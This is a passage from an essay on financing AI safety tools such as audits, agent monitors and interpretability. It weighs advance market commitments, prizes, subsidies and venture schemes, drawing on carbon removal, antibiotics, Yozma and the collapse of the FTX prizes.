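Funders can also update the specification as methods improve. The Alignment Research Center required new entries to deal with each counterexample it published. That kept the contest relevant, but it meant that an entrant's unfinished work could suddenly lose its value. For a tool that takes two years to build, a funder could instead set the rules for updates at the start. It might promise to use the three most capable models available on the delivery date and to pay for any tool that finds twice as many planted motives as the best free alternative. Investors would still bear the risk that a better free tool appears, but they should, because the funder would then have less need for the tool they financed.

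Finally, the funder can require users to pay part of the price, as AMCs for vaccines do. This should work for a bank that buys a monitor for its AI agents, because the bank will lose money if the monitor misses an attack. It is less reliable for safety audits, where developers may prefer a lenient auditor. Suppose an audit costs $200,000 and the developer pays 10%. If a favourable report is worth $50,000 in publicity, the developer will pay its $20,000 even if the audit is worthless as a safety check. An insurer that covers the developer's losses would be a better contributor, at least for the accidents it covers.

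## Will anyone keep buying when the subsidy ends?

A tool can meet its specification and still have no customers once the funder has paid out. Investors care about this from the start because they expect part of their return to come from later sales. The tool for finding hidden motives discussed earlier costs $20 million and has a 25% chance of success, so it has to bring in $80 million if it works for investors to break even on average, ignoring the cost of waiting. The subsidy has to cover any part of that $80 million that customers won't pay.

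| What investors expect if the tool works | Revenue from customers | Subsidy needed | Funder's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sales | $60 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| Moderate sales | $30 million | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| An even chance of moderate sales or none | $15 million | $65 million | $16.25 million |
| No sales | $0 | $80 million | $20 million |

In the last row, the funder pays the whole cost of development. It may get a useful tool, but it has not created a market.

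A one-time purchase can still make sense when the benefit lasts. A ton of carbon dioxide that a company removes from the air and stores permanently stays out even if nobody pays to remove another. But an audit of an AI model loses much of its value when the developer releases a new model a few months later. Demand for the pneumococcal vaccine lasted because Gavi kept buying doses after the top-up ran out.

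### Frontier's first four years

Frontier, the group of companies that inspired the proposed AMC for AI safety tools, has no organization like Gavi to take over from it. Its founders, including Stripe and Google, pledged $925 million in 2022 to buy carbon removal by 2030. According to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), its members have since raised the total to $1.8 billion. Anthropic is now a member.

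Most of the money goes into offtakes, which are contracts to buy carbon removal once a supplier delivers it. Frontier also pays some young companies in advance. Frontier's *Progress* (2026) reports that by October 2026 it had contracted $679 million for 1,835,427 tons, or about $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, 5% of the total, more than two thirds of it since the previous November. Frontier warns that suppliers may never deliver some of the rest. They have struggled with new hardware, slow verification and long waits for storage sites.

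The promise seems to have helped create suppliers. By Frontier's count, the number of carbon removal companies grew from about a dozen in 2022 to hundreds in 2026. More than 350 new corporate buyers have also bought almost four million tons, over twice as much as Frontier has contracted.

That looks like follow-on demand, but much of it may be for other products. Rink (2026) calculates in *Durable CDR Market Update* that buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier have received 90% of the tons delivered so far. In 2025, 80% of deliveries were biochar, a charcoal made from plant waste, which sold for about $136 a ton. Frontier excludes biochar from its count of long-lasting removal. Demand for some newer methods has fallen. Johnstone, Probst and colleagues (2026) found in *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* that contracts for capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air and storing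 it fell from about 843,000 tons in 2024 to 238,000 in 2025. Contracts for enhanced weathering, which uses crushed rock to absorb carbon dioxide, fell by almost half.

Frontier wants the industry to remove billions of tons of carbon dioxide a year. At its average price so far, removing one billion tons would cost $370 billion, about 200 times its entire commitment. Even at $100 a ton, it would cost $100 billion a year, which companies are unlikely to pay voluntarily. In a January 2025 letter to its buyers, Frontier called the lack of long-term customers a serious risk, and Frontier (2026) described future demand as its biggest worry.

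In response to that worry, Frontier plans in its new phase to back about 10 to 15 suppliers with contracts of eight to ten years, some lasting until 2040. Each project needs a "credible theory for how policies will cover the cost" by the time its contract expires. For example, a government might buy carbon removal itself or require polluters to buy it. Sweden will award $3.8 billion between 2026 and 2046 to projects that capture carbon from burning plant matter, according to *Demonstration and upscaling* (Nemet, Edwards and colleagues, 2026).

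Frontier has shown that a promise to buy can help start an industry, but not yet that other customers will sustain one. That should worry anyone planning an advance market commitment for AI safety tools, because many of these tools, like carbon removal, mainly benefit people who don't buy them.

### When the largest customer slows down

Microsoft made no formal AMC, but S&P Global's *CDR buying not ended; removals 'one piece' of decarbonization* (2026) put its carbon removal purchases at 36.4 million tons, about 20 times Frontier's. By Rink's figures, Microsoft accounted for 78.5% of the long-lasting carbon removal that companies had publicly reported buying by April 2026.

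That month, Microsoft staff told some developers that the company was pausing purchases, in one case for financial reasons, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). Microsoft replied that its programme had not ended, though it might change the pace or volume of its purchases. It soon signed another contract, for up to 650,000 tons over seven years, according to ESG Today's *Microsoft Signs First Major Carbon Removal Deal Since Reportedly Pausing Purchases*. "Pause" may therefore be too strong, but suppliers can no longer count on Microsoft to keep buying at the old rate.

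Microsoft said its earlier carbon removal purchases might be enough to meet its climate target, according to *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news agency CNA. A customer that buys only to meet a target has no reason to continue after reaching it. An AI developer could likewise buy enough testing to reassure its business customers and then stop.

The carbon removal industry is not in immediate danger. Giana Amador, head of the Carbon Removal Alliance, pointed out in Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026) that suppliers have yet to deliver much of what Microsoft ordered. Those contracts should support them for several years, but they don't help start-ups that haven't signed one.

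Rink is fairly optimistic about the other buyers, whose purchases grew by an average of 151% a year from 2021 to 2025. Johnstone and colleagues are less optimistic and note that these buyers added only a small volume. Both can be right, because these buyers started from almost nothing. Rink does not expect government policy to replace purchases on Microsoft's scale before 2029.

Well-known early customers do not always save a supplier. Running Tide, a carbon removal startup that experimented with sinking plant matter in the ocean, closed in 2024. It had signed 25 customers, including Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe, according to Trellis' *Deals with Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe fail to keep carbon removal startup alive*. In a statement quoted by DCD, the company blamed a shortage of buyers beyond the likes of Microsoft, but some scientists had doubted its methods.

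### An antibiotic that nobody bought

Antibiotics are an even clearer case of a valuable product with few sales. Doctors try to save a new antibiotic for patients whom older drugs can't help, because bacteria become resistant to widely used drugs. Hospitals benefit from having the drug available, but its maker earns money only when somebody uses it.

The US company Achaogen spent 15 years developing antibiotics against some of the most dangerous resistant bacteria. Its first drug, plazomicin, won US approval in June 2018. MedCity News reports that the drug brought in $783,000 that year, while the company had operating losses of more than $189 million. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. It had raised almost $800 million and was sold at auction for $16 million, according to AMR.Solutions (2024).

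The problem went beyond Achaogen's bad launch to the size of the market. CIDRAP's *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics* (2019) reports estimated combined sales of $101 million in a year for three new drugs for the same kind of infection, including plazomicin. Even if Achaogen had captured all of those sales, they would not have covered its losses for 2018. Plazomicin's next owner, Cipla, withdrew its application to sell the drug in the EU, saying that the cost of meeting regulators' requirements made it commercially unviable.

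Public money had helped pay for plazomicin's development. This push funding achieved its purpose, since the drug worked well enough to win approval, but Achaogen lacked income afterwards. A grant for a virology test could likewise produce a good test but leave no money to keep it up to date.

The UK no longer relies on sales to reward such drugs. Since 2022, England's National Health Service (NHS) has paid an annual subscription for two antibiotics, Pfizer's Zavicefta and Shionogi's Fetcroja, regardless of how much its hospitals use them. *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives*, a review of such schemes, describes this pilot and its expansion.

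| | Pilot | Expanded scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment for each drug | Up to £10 million | £5 million to £20 million from England, plus contributions from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland |
| Length of contract | Three years at first, with an option to extend to ten | Four years, planned to start in April 2026 |
| How the NHS sets the payment | An assessment of each drug's value | Scores for effectiveness, unmet need and benefit to the health system |

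England budgeted £100 million a year for its expanded antibiotic subscription scheme, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*.

The pilot shows that a health service can value an antibiotic and pay for its availability. It provides little evidence about whether subscriptions lead to new drugs, because both companies had finished developing theirs before the payments began. Zavicefta was also the best seller among the three drugs in the American figures. *The UK Antimicrobial Registry (UKAR)* describes a national registry that has, since May 2023, collected data on patients who receive new antibiotics. The data should help the NHS judge what the drugs are worth, but they won't show whether investors have returned to antibiotics.

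The UK is also too small to solve the problem alone. England's highest payment, £20 million (about $27 million) a year, would have covered about a seventh of Achaogen's losses in 2018. Sweden has tried paying for each use while guaranteeing the manufacturer a minimum income. *Overcoming challenges in the economic evaluation of interventions to optimise antibiotic use* found very limited progress elsewhere.

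A subscription could suit a test for severe risks. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to keep a virology test current and $50,000 to run it on each model. If developers order ten tests a year at $100,000 each, the evaluator has $500,000 left after running them and needs another $500,000 to cover upkeep. A government could pay that amount as a fixed annual fee for keeping the test ready. The evaluator would then depend less on pleasing developers. But the government would have to keep paying, so this would be a permanent public service rather than a temporary subsidy that creates a market.

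### A light bulb and a safer chip

The L Prize shows how a prize-winning product can fail with customers who have plenty of alternatives. In 2008 the US Department of Energy offered $10 million for an LED replacement for the ordinary 60-watt bulb that used less than 10 watts, gave off a similar amount of light and lasted more than 25,000 hours. Philips won in 2011, after long and demanding tests.

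The department had hoped the bulb would sell for about $22 in the first year and $8 by the third. When Philips put it on sale in 2012, it cost around $60 before discounts. It sold poorly, and Philips later dropped it, while cheaper LED bulbs took over the market.

Customers had little reason to pay for the extra efficiency. A 10-watt bulb used for 1,000 hours a year saves 2.5 kilowatt-hours compared with a 12.5-watt LED, which is worth 30 cents at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The judges had rewarded a better bulb than most households wanted to buy. The judges of an AI safety prize could make the same mistake by rewarding the most accurate tool when developers would rather use a slightly worse one that is free and works with their existing software.

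Between 2019 and 2025, the UK's Digital Security by Design programme used about £70 million of public money, alongside industry funding, to develop computer chips that are harder to attack. The chips use a design called CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. Many attacks exploit programs that read or write parts of memory they should not access. CHERI attaches limits to each memory address a program uses, and the chip blocks any attempt to go beyond them.

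The technology worked, and in 2022 the British chip designer Arm began supplying its prototype, Morello, to researchers and companies. But adoption was slow because chipmakers didn't want to pay for a new product without customers, and customers couldn't order chips that nobody sold. Software companies also had to adapt their programs, which was hard to justify while so few people had the chips. Smaller firms, such as Codasip, have since developed commercial versions, so the public money may still lead to a market.

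This example is the closest to AI security. Dedicated hardware for protecting model weights would face the same problem of each side waiting for the other, because data centres would have to redesign their systems around it. A funder could end the wait by ordering enough hardware for one large cluster. Other operators could then inspect and copy it, though they might still decide that the extra security wasn't worth the cost.

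### AI developers as customers

Most AI safety tools for advanced models have the same few potential customers, which makes the loss of any one of them serious. For example, a testing company might need $5 million a year after its subsidy ends and have five developers paying $1.5 million each. It would still have enough revenue if one left, but not if two did. If each has an independent 20% chance of leaving, the company has a 26% chance of falling short. With 500 customers paying $15,000 each and the same chance of leaving, the risk would be practically zero.

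Developers may not act independently. A slump in AI investment or the arrival of a good free tool could lead all five to cancel at once.

AI developers can also build tools themselves, as they already do for most evaluations in their system cards. They have the engineers, computers and models they need to copy a testing method, whereas Microsoft can't easily set up its own carbon removal industry. A subsidised tool that works will show developers what is possible, and they may make their own version or buy the company that made it, as OpenAI bought Promptfoo. Investors in a supplier that nobody acquired could then lose their money.

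An outside test may also find a problem that delays a release. Suppose that delaying a new model costs its developer $20 million a week, and the test has a 5% chance of finding a problem that takes four weeks to fix. The expected cost of delay is $4 million, or 40 times the $100,000 fee, so making the test free would hardly affect the decision to use it. A developer might still want the test if releasing the model with the problem would cost it more than the delay, but not if the harm would mostly fall on other people.

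A lasting market could still exist despite these disadvantages. Developers have kept hiring firms like Irregular and Alice, and OpenAI became interested in Goodfire after its own AI caused security breaches. Developers seem most willing to pay for tools that help with problems that hurt them directly. A funder has less reason to expect them to keep buying tools for rare disasters or tools whose results would be published.

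An AMC for AI safety tools could follow Frontier's new rule and favour products that the law is likely to require, such as the independent tests in the EU's code of practice. The subsidy would pay for the first years of use, giving regulators time to see whether the tool works before they make it compulsory. But if lawmakers then chose not to require the tool, its supplier would be in the same position as a carbon removal company waiting for a climate policy.

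Reducing the subsidy each year would reveal weak demand earlier than ending it all at once. For a $500,000 audit, the funder might pay 80% in the first year, 50% in the second and 20% in the third. Developers that leave when their share rises from $100,000 to $250,000 probably wouldn't have stayed at the full price. Investors would see them leave while there was still time to change the product, though they would want a larger subsidy at the start to make up for the risk.

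### Tools that can do without a market

Supporters of subsidies can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that software can remain useful after people stop paying for it. Each additional dose of vaccine or ton of carbon removal costs money, while another copy of a program costs almost nothing. If a funder pays for an interpretability tool and makes it open source, developers, universities and governments can use it without anyone creating a market.

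The funder would have to pay more at the beginning, because a tool that its makers give away earns nothing from customers. In the example that opened this section, the funder's average cost rises from $12.5 million to $20 million, but nobody has to go without the tool because of its price. That may be better than a smaller subsidy for a company that goes bankrupt three years later, leaving the software unavailable.

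Open-source software still has costs. Somebody has to make it easy for outsiders to run, which the finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had not done, and adapt interpretability tools when developers change how their models work. If this work takes two engineers at a total cost of $500,000 a year, five years of maintenance would cost $2.5 million. A funder could set that money aside at the start, and it would be far less than the cost of keeping a whole company in business.

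Evaluation needs more upkeep because tests go out of date. Every audit needs skilled people, even if their software is free. Open software therefore makes continued buying after the subsidy much less important for interpretability than for audits, but a developer must still be willing to use the tool and act on the results.

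## Does subsidy bring in new private money?

Suppose a manager raising a fund for AI security start-ups would get $70 million from private investors without any help. A foundation then offers $20 million of first-loss capital, and the private investors put in $80 million. The leverage ratio is four to one, but only $10 million of the private money is additional, or 50 cents per foundation dollar.

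Even that $10 million may not be new to AI safety, because the investors might have moved it from another security fund. It also does little good if the manager spends it on agent monitoring, which already has plenty of investors. Additionality is harder to calculate than leverage, because it requires estimating what people would have invested without the subsidy.

### What prizes claim to have attracted

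The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed spacecraft into space twice within two weeks. Its organisers announced it in 1996 and paid out in 2004. XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All* puts the 26 teams' investment at over $100 million, a figure that supporters of prizes for AI safety often repeat. But in Scientific American's *Winner Takes All*, XPRIZE's head of media relations put everybody's research spending at "a little over $60 million".

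Kay's *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (2011) puts the winning team's spending at about $30 million. On the lower total, half of the money came from that team, whose backer was Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. The prize was only $10 million, so it can't have been the team's only motive. Kay thinks contestants also wanted a reputation, experience and a chance at the business that might follow. The prize may have given Allen a reason to pay for a spacecraft, or he may have wanted one anyway.

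High spending is not a benefit in itself either. In the race described earlier, ten teams each spent $1 million on a task that one of them could have done alone. The sponsor could report ten times the leverage it would have had with a single team, for the same result.

The claims for carbon removal are larger. XPRIZE (2026) reports that companies in its $100 million contest raised $3.3 billion "during and following" the prize period, which it calls a 33-fold return on the prize money. In the same announcement, XPRIZE puts research and development that "may not have occurred otherwise" at just over $300 million, about three times the prize money, but does not explain how it calculated this figure.

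The $3.3 billion includes money that investors would have put into these companies for other reasons. A promising company had good reason to enter the contest, whether or not it needed the prize to attract investors. Scientific American also points out that in 2022, a year after the contest began, Frontier's founders made their $925 million pledge and the US expanded its subsidies for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The same investment could be attributed to the prize, the pledge or the subsidies. XPRIZE's best evidence of the prize's effect is that more than half of the 1,334 teams formed after the contest began, though some of them may have formed because of the pledge.

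A better test would compare teams that narrowly won one of the contest's early awards with teams that narrowly missed. If the winners later raised an average of $20 million each and the others $14 million, the award probably added about $6 million per winner. But because both groups entered the contest, this would measure only the effect of winning, not how much private money the contest itself attracted. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar technologies with and without a prize, as they could when the Royal Agricultural Society of England rotated its prize categories.

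Few modern prizes allow such a comparison. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found little quantitative evidence on how prizes affect innovation, and Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes itself, still calls the evidence "emergent". An interpretability prize would be hard to evaluate for the same reason. If Goodfire entered and then raised another $150 million, the organisers could count all of it as leverage, although Goodfire had already raised that much without a prize.

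### Four government venture schemes

Governments have tried for decades to get private investors to back start-ups. Four schemes are useful here because they divided gains and losses differently.

| Scheme | What the government offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| WFG, Germany, 1975 | To cover up to 75% of one fund's losses | 70% of its companies lost money, and no wider market followed |
| Inbal, Israel, 1991 | To guarantee 70% of the value of publicly traded funds | Four funds raised $76 million and attracted few imitators |
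| Yozma, Israel, 1993 | Up to 40% of the capital of ten funds, which investors could buy out at cost | The funds raised $256 million, and a large industry followed |
| Participating securities, US, 1994 | Up to $2 for each private dollar, in return for about a tenth of the profits | Investors joined in, but the government lost heavily |

The Deutsche Wagnisfinanzierungsgesellschaft (WFG) was Germany's first venture capital fund. Twenty-nine banks supplied its capital, which grew from DM 10 million to DM 50 million. *The Genesis of Venture Capital* (Becker and Hellmann, 2003) calculates that its investments returned −25% a year before the government's payments and −11% after them. American venture capital was booming at the time, so a worldwide slump did not cause the losses.

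The government paid DM 37.7 million towards the WFG's lifetime loss of DM 38.4 million, or 98% of it, although the guarantee covered only 75%. This is probably because the WFG lost money in each of its first nine years and made small profits only after the government had left. If its losses had reached about DM 50 million by then, 75% of them would roughly match what the government paid. The banks kept the later profits. A funder that guarantees losses on a young fund should make sure that it gets some money back if the fund recovers.

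The guarantee persuaded the banks to invest but gave them little reason to care about the results. They worried more about their reputations and about competing with their own lending, while the government wanted new technology to reach the market. The WFG let entrepreneurs buy back its shares at cost plus modest interest. Six of the 14 with profitable businesses did so, so the fund made almost no profit from those businesses to offset its losses. A German professor had warned against capping returns this way before the fund opened.

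The WFG also had to limit its financing to companies with no other source of money, which should have ensured additionality. In practice, this left it with many companies that other investors had good reason to avoid. Some entrepreneurs passed its long screening process and then used its approval to raise money elsewhere. That private money may well have been additional, but the WFG had paid for the screening and earned nothing from it. A fund for AI safety tools would do better to finance only certain kinds of tools, such as tests for severe risks, than to require that every other investor has turned a company down.

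Better terms might not have saved the WFG. Independent venture funds that entered Germany in the early 1980s did badly too, although neither the banks nor the government controlled them. The WFG received only about 150 business plans a year, and ambitious young Germans preferred secure jobs at large companies. "Availability of money was never the problem," one interviewee told Becker and Hellmann. Money may not be the problem either for evaluators that have capable staff and interested investors but only five possible customers.

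### Why Yozma worked and Inbal did not

Israel tried both approaches within two years. The state insurance company Inbal protected investors against losses, while Yozma increased their gains. Yozma put $8 million into each of ten private funds and gave the other investors five years to buy out its stake at cost. The contrast suggests that investors respond better to the chance of larger gains than to protection from losses.

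But Avnimelech and Teubal (2005), in *Evolutionary Innovation and High Tech Policy*, list many other differences:

- Inbal's funds sold shares to the public on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange. Yozma's were partnerships, the usual form in the US, which gave managers stronger incentives.
- Each Yozma fund had to include a reputable foreign financial institution, which brought experience and contacts as well as money. Inbal attracted no new foreign investors.
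- Yozma chose managers partly for their skill in venture capital, while Inbal relied on administrative and financial criteria.
- Yozma had only ten places, so investors had a reason to hurry. Inbal set no limit on numbers or time.
- Inbal's officials often interfered in the funds they supported. Yozma's stayed out of daily business.

Bureaucracy alone may explain much of Inbal's failure. Globes' *Venture Capital and Diversified Funds* describes Inbal's funds as popular with the public, but says that tight regulations and an annual premium of 0.2% put off managers. One $7 million fund gave up its guarantee in 1994 to escape both. Yozma's designers also had the advantage of seeing Inbal fail first.

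Yozma also came at a good time. Engineers were arriving from the former Soviet Union, military companies had laid off hundreds more, and the government was spending heavily on research grants. A 1987 report had found that 60% of state-backed projects that succeeded technically could not raise money for marketing and had to close. Israel therefore had many start-ups with working products but too little capital, which a venture scheme can supply. AI safety has less of this shortage in agent security, where capital is plentiful, and in tests for severe risks, where customers are scarce instead.

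How much private money Yozma brought in depends on which funds are counted. Its own ten funds raised $256 million, of which about $80 million came from the government, so each public dollar was matched by roughly $2.20. If all the venture capital and private equity that Israeli funds raised from 1993 to 2000 is credited to Yozma, the figure is over $90 per dollar of its $100 million budget. But nearly half of that money arrived in 2000, at the height of the internet boom. In 1993, Yozma's first year, 60% of the money went to funds outside the scheme, and some of those investors had probably made their plans before it started.

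Avnimelech and Teubal nevertheless think Yozma was critical, because most of its funds became leading Israeli venture firms and others copied their methods. This is plausible, but their assessment is largely qualitative, and there is no similar country without a Yozma to compare with Israel. Israel has since launched another fund under the same name. Israel Innovation Authority's *Yozma Fund Deploys USD 450M to Strengthen Israeli Venture Capital Funds* (2026) gives a target of more than $2 billion in "total fundraising". If that total includes the government's $450 million, the ratio of other money to government money would be about 3.4 to one rather than 4.4 to one.

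### How good funds lost the US government money

The American scheme shows that sharing gains does not always work. Like Yozma, it let private investors keep most of the profit on public money. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, licensed private funds to invest in small companies. The SBA's *Guaranteed 4.754% Participating Securities Participation Certificates* (2004) shows that the public share came from selling investors ten-year certificates with a government guarantee. Under that guarantee, the government bore the certificate holders' risk on the start-ups.

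Suppose two funds each have $10 million of private money and $20 million from the government. The government is repaid first and gets 10% of any profit. One fund doubles to $60 million and the other shrinks to $12 million, so together they turn $60 million into $72 million, a gain of 20%. The government earns $3 million on the good fund but loses $8 million on the bad one, for a net loss of $5 million, ignoring interest, while the private investors gain $17 million.

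In May 2004, the SBA Office of Inspector General's *The SBIC Program* reported officials' projection that the programme would cost the government almost $2 billion on an outstanding portfolio of $5 billion. The SBA stopped making new commitments of participating securities that October. At a U.S. House hearing the following year, a committee member cited the agency's own finding that funds licensed between 1994 and 2000 had done as well as ordinary venture funds of the same age. He also noted that over $2.5 billion of the government-backed money had gone in between 1998 and 2000, just before the market crashed.

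The funds' managers were therefore not obviously worse than other managers. The government had supplied up to two thirds of the capital for about a tenth of the profit, and its timing was unlucky. Yozma limited its stake to 40% and its budget to $100 million, and it invested near the start of a boom. If it had started in 1999 on the same terms, it might have a very different reputation. A public fund for AI companies would face similar risks if it invested most of its money at the top of the AI market.

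This evidence does not show whether the American scheme brought in private money that would not have been invested otherwise. Funds that performed like their unsubsidised rivals may not have needed the subsidy, or it may have helped new managers get started. The SBA later tried a separate scheme for funds that made at least half of their investments in companies that had never had positive cash flow. The SBA stopped taking applications for that scheme in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SBA Small Business Investment Company Program* (2018).

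### Leverage in development finance

Development banks have the most experience with blended finance. In 2015 they hoped to turn billions of public dollars into trillions of investment in poorer countries. *Blended Finance in the Poorest Countries* (Attridge and Engen, Overseas Development Institute, 2019) estimated that each dollar from development banks and similar institutions brought in 75 cents of private money, and only 37 cents in low-income countries.

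More recent figures look much better, depending on the denominator. World Bank Group's *The Role of Blended Finance in an Evolving Global Context* (2025) adds up a group of development banks' blended projects for 2023:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Public money on generous terms | $1.8 billion |
| Development banks' own money | $7.8 billion |
| Other public money at commercial rates | $4.8 billion |
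| Other money on generous terms | $0.1 billion |
| Private investors | $18.1 billion |

Dividing the private money by the $1.8 billion gives a ratio of ten to one, and dividing it by all $14.5 billion of the other money gives 1.25 to one. The first ratio is useful to a donor that wants to stretch a small subsidy, while the second better indicates how much public money the projects needed. Neither shows how much the private investors would have spent without the public money.

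The OECD reports figures from Convergence, an organisation that tracks blended finance, showing that deals over $100 million had an average leverage ratio of 5.1 when a development bank also invested at market rates and 2.5 when none did. This may mean that private investors trust a development bank's judgement. The way leverage is counted may also explain part of the difference. *From Promise to Performance* (Toledano, Camelo Vega and Wilke, 2025) defines leverage to include commercial money from public institutions, and if Convergence does the same, a development bank's own investment raises the ratio.

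Average ratios for individual years are close to useless. For funds of $250 million to $500 million, the average was 0.1 in 2017 and 13.6 in 2022. Convergence's sample has only 140 funds, spread over ten years and six size groups, so most of these averages cover just a few funds. Anyone designing a fund for AI safety tools could find a precedent among them for almost any ratio.

### Why the results fell short

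Much of the public money in these funds does not protect private investors. The OECD counted 1,341 investments by donors and development banks in funds between 2016 and 2023. In 971 of them, the public investor held ordinary shares on the same terms as everyone else, and it took the riskiest position in only 259. Public institutions often avoid the risk they are supposed to absorb because they are worried about their own losses.

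Setting up the funds is also expensive. The OECD found more than 200 different structures in use, many needing their own legal and financial work, and public investors' different budget cycles and reporting rules add further delays. Toledano and colleagues, who interviewed experts across the industry, describe a "complexity premium" that raises the cost of capital. If legal and design work costs $1.5 million, it takes up 0.3% of a $500 million fund but 7.5% of a $20 million one. A fund for AI safety tools would probably be closer to $20 million.

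Overgenerous terms also waste money. If private investors would put $80 million into a fund with a $10 million cushion, raising the cushion to $20 million brings in no more private money. Funders struggle to find the right size because managers rarely publish their losses or deal terms. Toledano and colleagues found that many deals include subsidies without clear evidence of a market failure. Public funders sometimes compete with each other for the same deals, which lets investors hold out for better terms.

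An auction could reduce this waste. The funder would ask several groups of investors for the smallest cushion they would accept and choose the lowest bid. But the lowest bidder is quite likely to be a group that would have invested anyway. The funder would also have to decide beforehand which tools the fund may finance, or the auction would favour managers who planned to buy shares in popular security companies.

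A high leverage ratio, the amount of private money per dollar of public money, can be a bad sign. Suppose one fund puts $5 million of public money into agent monitoring alongside $95 million from private investors, and a second puts $50 million into tests for severe risks alongside $50 million from private investors. The ratios are 19 to one and one to one. If investors would have put the $95 million into agent monitoring anyway, but nothing into the tests without the subsidy, only the second fund brought in new private money.

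### Whether grants attract investors

The best causal evidence comes from push funding. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied US Department of Energy research grants to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition before they knew how many would win, so companies just below the cutoff were much like those just above it, apart from the grant. Howell could therefore compare what happened to the two groups afterwards.

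An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. Grant recipients also earned more revenue and produced more patents. The effect was larger for companies that had more trouble raising money. Later grants of about $1 million did not have the same effect on venture capital.

These results can be used to separate the private investment that follows grants (leverage) from the investment that grants cause (additionality). A hundred early grants would cost $15 million, and 19 of the companies would later raise venture capital. If each raised $5 million (an invented figure), the programme could report $95 million of private investment, more than six dollars for each dollar it spent. But ten of the companies would have raised money anyway, so the grants caused only nine investments worth $45 million, or three dollars for each public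 dollar. Even this could overstate the gain to the economy, because investors who backed a grant recipient may have passed over another company.

Howell thinks the grants worked because companies used the money to build prototypes that investors could judge, and probably not because a grant showed that experts had approved the company. That explanation fits interpretability start-ups fairly well. A team with an untested idea for finding hidden motives in AI models could use $150,000 to try it on a small one, which would give investors some evidence of whether it works. A grant would help less where investors already believe the tool works but doubt that anyone will buy it. Howell studied energy companies, so the size of the effect may be quite different in AI.

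A funder could repeat Howell's method by ranking applicants before setting the number of grants, then tracking both winners and losers. AI safety may have too few start-ups for this to give a clear answer soon. With 20 companies on each side of the cutoff, her percentages would mean that about four winners and two losers raised venture capital, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take more than 200 companies on each side. Until there are that many, a funder could record which companies built a working prototype or signed a paying customer, since those results come sooner and more companies are likely to achieve them.

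## Will the promise be kept, and kept in time?

Investors who finance a tool today rely on a funder's promise to pay for it several years from now. Before then, the funder may go bankrupt, lose interest or change the rules, or AI may change so much that nobody needs the tool. Investors allow for these risks when they decide what the promise is worth.

The $20 million tool for finding hidden motives, with a 25% chance of success and $30 million of expected sales, needed a subsidy of $50 million if investors ignored the cost of waiting. If they see only an 80% chance that the funder will pay, the subsidy S has to satisfy

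0.25 × (30 + 0.8 × S) = 20

which makes it $62.5 million. If they see a 50% chance, it has to be $100 million. An honest funder still pays for these doubts. Its average cost rises from $12.5 million to $15.6 million in the first case and $25 million in the second, so it can afford to spend a good deal on being believed.

### The FTX prizes

One large funder of AI safety has already failed in the middle of its contests. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views about AI. It thought, for example, that if AI able to replace any human worker arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it, with catastrophic results. Anyone who persuaded the fund to lower that figure to 7% or raise it to 35% would win $500,000.

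The fund tried to show that its judging would be fair. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead explained that an outside panel of skilled forecasters would look for deserving entrants whom the fund's own judges had passed over. The panel could have corrected biased judging, but it couldn't ensure that the fund would have the money to pay. In November FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, by then writing only for himself, told contestants that they would probably never be paid.

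Later that month, Open Philanthropy (2022) announced its own contest so that entrants' work would not go to waste. It described this as a new contest, not a continuation, with a smaller prize pool, different judges and different winning criteria. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that the contest drew 135 entries and awarded six prizes totaling $225,000. The top prizes were $50,000, so someone who had been aiming for $500,000 could win a tenth of that, nine months after the original deadline.

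Those were essay contests, and an essay costs little to write. FTX's collapse also seems to have ended a contest for evaluation tools. The Center for AI Safety's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered up to $500,000 for new safety tests, with support from a Future Fund programme, but the centre then cancelled the contest. Oliver Z, who worked at the centre, wrote in a forum comment, apparently about this contest, that the money was lost when FTX collapsed. No other funder seems to have taken over. The centre's later SafeBench competition offered half as much for similar work, according to the centre's *Field Building*, but did not start until 2024. Open Philanthropy also gave $49,500 to the Inverse Scaling Prize, though that grant may not have replaced FTX money.

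A signed contract would probably not have helped much, because prize winners would have had to wait with the other creditors. Delaney recommends paying prizes from a reputable funding vehicle with very little risk of bankruptcy. The safest arrangement is for the funder to give the money to an independent trustee before anyone starts work.

### A bank for advance market commitments

The donors to the pneumococcal advance market commitment (AMC) did roughly this, using the World Bank to hold their money in trust. Smaller schemes can't justify their own trust fund, and many fall outside a development bank's mandate. In August 2026 CGD therefore proposed a permanent institution, "the AMC bank", that would hold funds, standardise contracts, arrange independent verification and make the payments. CGD thinks AMCs have remained rare partly because each takes so long to design and few institutions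 can run them. It has not settled who would host the bank and expects it to take time to build.

The bank could also hold less money than it promised in total. Suppose it promised $50 million for each of ten products, each with an independent 25% chance of success. It would owe $125 million on average, and reserves of $250 million would have a 98% chance of covering everything it owed, so donors would not have to set aside the full $500 million. But AI safety tools may not succeed independently. A single more capable AI model could help several teams finish at once, and suppliers who foresaw this would want the full amount in trust.

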